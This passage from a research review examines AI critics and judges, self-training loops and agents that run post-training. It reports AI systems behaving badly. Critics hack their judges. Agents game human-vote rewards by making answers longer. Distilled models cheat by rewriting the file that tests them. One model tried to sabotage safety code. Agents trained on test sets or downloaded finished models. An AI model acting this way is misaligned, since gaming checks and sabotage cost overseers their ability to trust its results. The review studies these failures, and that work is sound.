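Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy could reason at length and still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The DeepMind judge was also stronger, and its critics had to be much briefer. Without a length limit, the DeepMind critic hacked its judge too, so both experiments suggest that critics tend to hack judges. The experiments differ mainly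 in how well their set-ups limited the hacking. Some of the difference could also be chance, because the main curves of Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself.

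| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked the answer: unopposed → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
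| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct answers stayed about the same. Training needs this change because it increases the expected reward for a correct answer relative to a wrong one.

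Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. These conditions are hard to separate from general capability, because there were only five pairings and the three successful ones also used the most capable models. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), the same team added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

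The DeepMind team found a similar difficulty when it trained a critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. A developer therefore can't make up for a very poor judge just by improving the critic, because the critic's knowledge is of little use if the critic can't persuade the judge.

The research group Arcadia Alignment disagrees with the DeepMind team about whether the critic needs training. It imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that the judge scored best for each side. On programming and formal proofs, selecting solutions against the judge alone lowered accuracy, but adding an ordinary prompted critic prevented this. Selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference.

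This matters for the claim that debate can keep pace with the policy. If a fixed critic is enough, much of the benefit comes from giving the judge more information, and the policy might eventually learn to fool the fixed critic too. But Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, and its critics couldn't reason privately before answering. Selecting among existing answers also can't reproduce how a trick spreads from one problem to another during training. The researchers acknowledge that critic training might help only under stronger optimisation.

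Guan and Hou tried to train models in a more elaborate form of debate, designed to prevent buried flaws, but the attempt failed outright. In this form, one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, which Guan and Hou attribute to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. However, their models had only 1 billion parameters, and the model making the claims received at most 20 rounds of updates, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models could learn.

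### Tasks without an answer key

The DeepMind result probably carries over best to tasks where a critic can point to something the judge can check, such as a misquoted source, a missing control group or a contradiction between two chapters. Finding such a flaw in a long report is hard, but confirming it may require reading only one paragraph. Debate could even help more on these tasks than in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so when a critic found a faulty step, the judge often still had to work out whether the answer was wrong. A judge that scores the reasoning could count the faulty step against the solution.

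Debate will probably help less with judgments of taste or value. The judge can't calculate whether an essay is moving or a policy is fair, and a critic can always find something to dislike. If the judge rewards whichever side sounds more confident, the solver may learn to write defensively rather than to write well.

This is difficult to test because it requires a measure of quality that the policy cannot exploit. The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge that is not used in training. But a policy can exploit that judge too, as the invented refusals on Arena-Hard showed.

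A developer can also make the critic prove its objections. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one claim in a biography that it thinks is false, and an external checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, and otherwise the writer does. Harsh language doesn't increase the critic's reward because no judge decides who argued better. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* reached 88.9% factual precision, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim, and needed 5.7 times fewer checks during training. A developer would still need an AI judge to assess whether a biography is interesting and includes the most important events, but could leave factual accuracy to the external checker.

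## When models judge and train their successors

Developers can use AI models for more of the training process than scoring. One model can write problems for its successor, supply the answers and check them, and AI agents can run a whole post-training job. This saves human work but gives people fewer chances to notice mistakes.

### A model that scores its own answers

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tried an early version of this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model, a Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and learned to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The updated model then did the same. Over three rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from about 10% to 20%, and it also became a better judge. But its answers more than doubled in length. The benchmark's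 AI judge tended to favor long answers, so part of the gain may have come from length alone.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge trained on its own scores can reinforce its own biases, while a frozen judge stops helping once the policy has learned every distinction the judge can make. Their loop trains three models in turn. A challenger writes tasks on which the solver gets low scores, the solver learns to answer them, and the judge learns from pairs of answers. They rank each pair by how the answers were produced, without using the judge's own scores. The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver trains on answering. An answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

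J-Zero scored on average 4.2 points above the baselines on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points above them on tasks without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines declined after two. The assumed ranking is only right on average, though, and the judge could learn a shortcut from it, such as rewarding length if assembled answers are usually longer. The loop also started from a reward model already trained on preference data, much as DeepSeek-V4's self-judging relies on a small set of human annotations.

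### How agreement replaces correctness

A model can do without a judge on problems with a short final answer by answering each one many times and treating the most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. When they trained it on problems from the MATH and AIME collections, it did about as well on new problems as a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy was at first similar to that of a model trained on the true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving.

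After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because all 32 answers agreed, each earned the full reward.

The process starts when a model's answers to the same problem disagree. Suppose five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, and 15 is correct. If the majority answer is rewarded, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.72 and each correct one −1.21. Training then makes the correct answer rarer, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin.

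He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the samples, and training ran to its optimum against that vote with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the share would become

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, a majority of 62.5% would grow to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. A real update moves only part of the way toward these values. But as long as the same answer keeps the majority, the policy ends up giving it every time, even if it is wrong, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account.

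The experiments, mostly with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fit this account. The team trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. In three cases, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct. In the other 22, it only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

On a large set of problems, all five self-generated rewards in the comparison raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Majority voting was among the slowest to decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because each extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings the team found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

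Majority voting stayed stable with training sets of 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong still improved results on other problems, presumably because the model was more often right about those.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the effect of dataset size to the parameters that all problems share. Training on one problem strengthens the favorite answer to that problem, but a general habit, such as a preference for a certain number, gets a push from every problem at once. In Ding's simplified model, where each problem has two possible answers, the habit takes over once the number of problems exceeds roughly

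$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared habit affects each problem, and $G$ shrinks as the model's initial confidence grows. The 2.6 comes from simulations. With $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold is about 500 problems if the model initially gives its most common answer 62% of the time, and about 10,000 if it initially gives it 75% of the time.

Ding also trained a small Transformer this way. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory, applied to the untrained network, was no more accurate at predicting which runs would collapse than simply predicting that all of them would. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact threshold.

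Shafayat and colleagues found three partial remedies. A developer can stop training when performance peaks, using the true answers to 1% of the problems to find that point. The starting model can cast all the votes once, so that the labels stay fixed as the policy changes. Or training can use only the easiest third of the problems, which delays the hacking considerably. All three keep the policy fairly close to what the starting model could already do. Encouraging more varied answers doesn't remove that limit. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the correct one among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority.

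The damage from collapse may be narrow. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained by majority vote did about as well on coding and general-knowledge tests after their mathematics performance collapsed as before. They had probably learned to put the same wrong answer in the final box every time, while most of their reasoning stayed intact.

Self-checking works better when checking is much easier than solving. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked their own expressions. The rewards became less accurate around step 200 as the policy tried to exploit the check, then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. A model can check a sum with a few steps of arithmetic, but it has no comparably easy way to judge its own research report.

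### Models that write the next model's problems

In R-Zero, a method from 2025, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another copy solves them. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree, which suggests that the question is of the right difficulty. The solver then trains on the majority answers.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid questions had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous terms.

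R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps only questions on which the solver's repeated answers partly agree, and 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. A question with no correct answer probably produces answers as scattered as those to a hard question, so the filter can't distinguish the two.

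The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing wording, and this comparison split the most common type into 22 groups as if they were different.

To test whether invalid questions hurt performance, the team trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for the other. Invalid questions therefore explain part of R-Zero's decline.

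Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the starting model to detect repeated question types. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the starting model, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest needs no outside help once the loop is running, but its solver learned to recognize bad questions from labels produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to produce such labels.

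Other loops have had mixed results. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites figures showing that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% to 63%, and that accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, a similar method for questions about images. But *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy rose over three rounds, and the image-reasoning model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving in its fifth round. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) made most of their gains early and then levelled off. Three to five rounds may be too few to reveal a decline, since R-Zero's mathematics score also rose until the third round.

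### When errors settle and when they grow

A simple model shows what decides whether such a loop gets worse. Let $e_t$ be the number of undetected errors per 1,000 training examples that generation $t$ produces. The next generation repeats a share $s$ of them and adds $a$ new ones:

$$e_{t+1}=s\,e_t+a$$

Errors settle at $a/(1-s)$ if $s$ is below 1 and keep growing if $s$ is 1 or more. The table starts from zero errors and adds two per generation.

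| Share passed on ($s$) | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | none |
| 1.2 | 2 | 14.9 | 51.9 | 373 | none |

In the first five generations, a loop that will settle at 20 errors looks much like one that will never settle, so a short experiment may not be enough to tell them apart.

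A share above 1 is possible because training can multiply an error. If checks catch a share $d$ of the inherited errors and training multiplies the rest by $g$, then $s=g(1-d)$, and errors settle only if

$$d>1-\frac{1}{g}$$

If training triples an error's frequency, the checks have to catch more than two thirds of cases. In practice, both $s$ and $d$ change. When the judge comes from the same family as the policy, $d$ may fall as both models learn the same mistake. It can also rise sharply once a person spots the pattern and can search for it. Developers can lower $s$ by starting each generation from a fresh pretrained model, so that errors carry over only through the training data and the judge.

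### The goblin case

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, described earlier, lasted through several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which some users found oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was investigating the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming.

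Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in the optional Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language, but that explained only part of the higher rate.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with creature words. OpenAI calls this reward a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether a trained reward model or a prompted judge produced it.

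This reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning made the model still more likely to mention goblins. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the pattern, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

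In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for transfer is good but indirect. OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the goblin data, and it is unclear whether GPT-5.5's own training still used the Nerdy reward. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the habit came through the reused data. In the compounding model's terms, $d$ was close to zero for months and rose only when someone knew which words to look for.

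### Do models that cheat write flawed tasks?

This loop would be more serious if it began with a model that had learned to cheat. Such a model might leave loopholes in the training tasks it wrote and checked, and its successor would then learn to cheat more. There is evidence for some steps of this hypothesis, but no experiment seems to have tested the whole chain.

Flawed tasks are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks for AI agents. Three frontier models, told to look for hacks but not shown the checking code, found at least one hack in 22% of the tasks. Such flaws also affect training. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a model trained on 3,500 unfiltered tasks did clearly worse on average than one trained on a selected set. Some of the unfiltered tasks rewarded agents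 for finding leaked answers, and others gave no reward for correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong.

Cheating can also pass from one model to another. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle that a model can either solve or get past by rewriting the file that tests the solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions as examples for smaller models, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The filter couldn't remove them because it only checked whether a solution passed.

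Two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hardly cheated after learning from these examples, but after reinforcement learning they cheated in more than 96% of the final evaluations. Neither learned to cheat when the team skipped the examples and went straight to reinforcement learning. Going from 1.2% to 96% is an 80-fold increase, so by the formula above, a check would have to remove almost 99% of the cheats to keep the problem from growing. However, Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same examples and almost never cheated.

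In this experiment the students copied a teacher's solutions, and people designed the puzzles. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to testing the hypothesis: their model learned to cheat on tests and then tried to sabotage code for safety research. A more direct experiment would compare two versions of one model, only one of which had learned to cheat. Both would write and check tasks, and researchers would count the loopholes each version left. Some of the tasks should seem unlikely to be inspected, since a reward-seeking model might leave loopholes only in those.

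Developers already use AI to check tasks and graders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that tests each solution in a separate environment, so an agent can't tamper with the checker. AI judges then look for cheating in solutions that passed, and check whether tasks that every attempt failed are broken or underspecified. This should catch many flaws, unless the judges have learned to overlook the tricks the policy uses.

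### Agents that run the whole job

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents that took over post-training completely. Ten frontier models each had six days to turn the same pretrained model, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, into a useful assistant. Each could use up to 1,000 GPU-hours and spend up to 300 dollars on calls to its own model. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

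The team tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. Because people tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, the main rating adjusts for length and formatting. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of votes between the two. The table also shows how much of the gap between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's own assistant each agent closed, as a median over 12 benchmarks.

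| Agent | GPU-hours used | Benchmark gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
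| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |

NVIDIA's assistant, with reasoning switched off, was rated 1,094 after an adjustment for style, level with the best agent's model. Without that adjustment, NVIDIA's assistant led by 1,182 to 1,161.

Agents that used more compute did not produce better-rated models. The rank correlation between GPU-hours and rating was −0.21. With ten agents, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, and each agent ran only once. The agents also chose how much compute to use, so a weak agent may have used more compute because its training kept failing. Huang and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show that compute is unimportant. A better test would give the same agent several compute budgets.

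The records show that agents wasted much of their time and compute. They lost hours to memory errors, full disks and models that never stopped generating text. GPT-6 Astra submitted its final model at hour 43 of 144 and kept training afterward, but never replaced the submission.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in human ratings, but benchmark scores barely changed. Human votes are also a proxy reward, and the agents learned what raised them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model gained the most, 172 points, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. This was partly a real improvement, because the original answers were often too short to be useful. But one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model accordingly. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's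 model gained 68 points in human ratings while its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

The agents trained a smaller, separate model and did not themselves change, so the loop was not closed. Huang and colleagues found no training on test questions. They had not told the agents which benchmark to target, partly to reduce the incentive to cheat. In PostTrainBench, an earlier test in which agents trained a model for one named benchmark, some agents trained the model on the test set or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own.

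### Experiments or the final run

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

These shares suggest that experiments would limit a self-improvement loop more than final runs would, at least financially. If OpenAI's final runs had cost nothing, the same budget would have covered only about 1.1 times as much work. If everything else had cost half as much, it would have covered 1.8 times as much. For MiniMax the figures are 1.3 and 1.6. An agent that chooses experiments well could therefore speed up such a loop considerably, even if the final run stayed just as expensive. The agents in RSI Arena were not yet that efficient, since they ran 5,391 GPU jobs to produce ten models.

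The estimates are rough. The shares are of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation was probably higher. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost is uncertain. OpenAI's figure comes from 2024, before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

Denain and Wu also consider whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. A loop that was advancing the frontier would have no leaders' results to build on, so it would have to spend compute on its own failed experiments.

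Cheaper experiments also don't eliminate delays. A developer can run many experiments at once, but the final training run has to wait for their results and then takes time itself. If each generation of models helps train the next, these delays add up. Reward hacking could lengthen them, because if an AI judge overrates a training recipe in small experiments, the developer may not discover the error until the final run is over.
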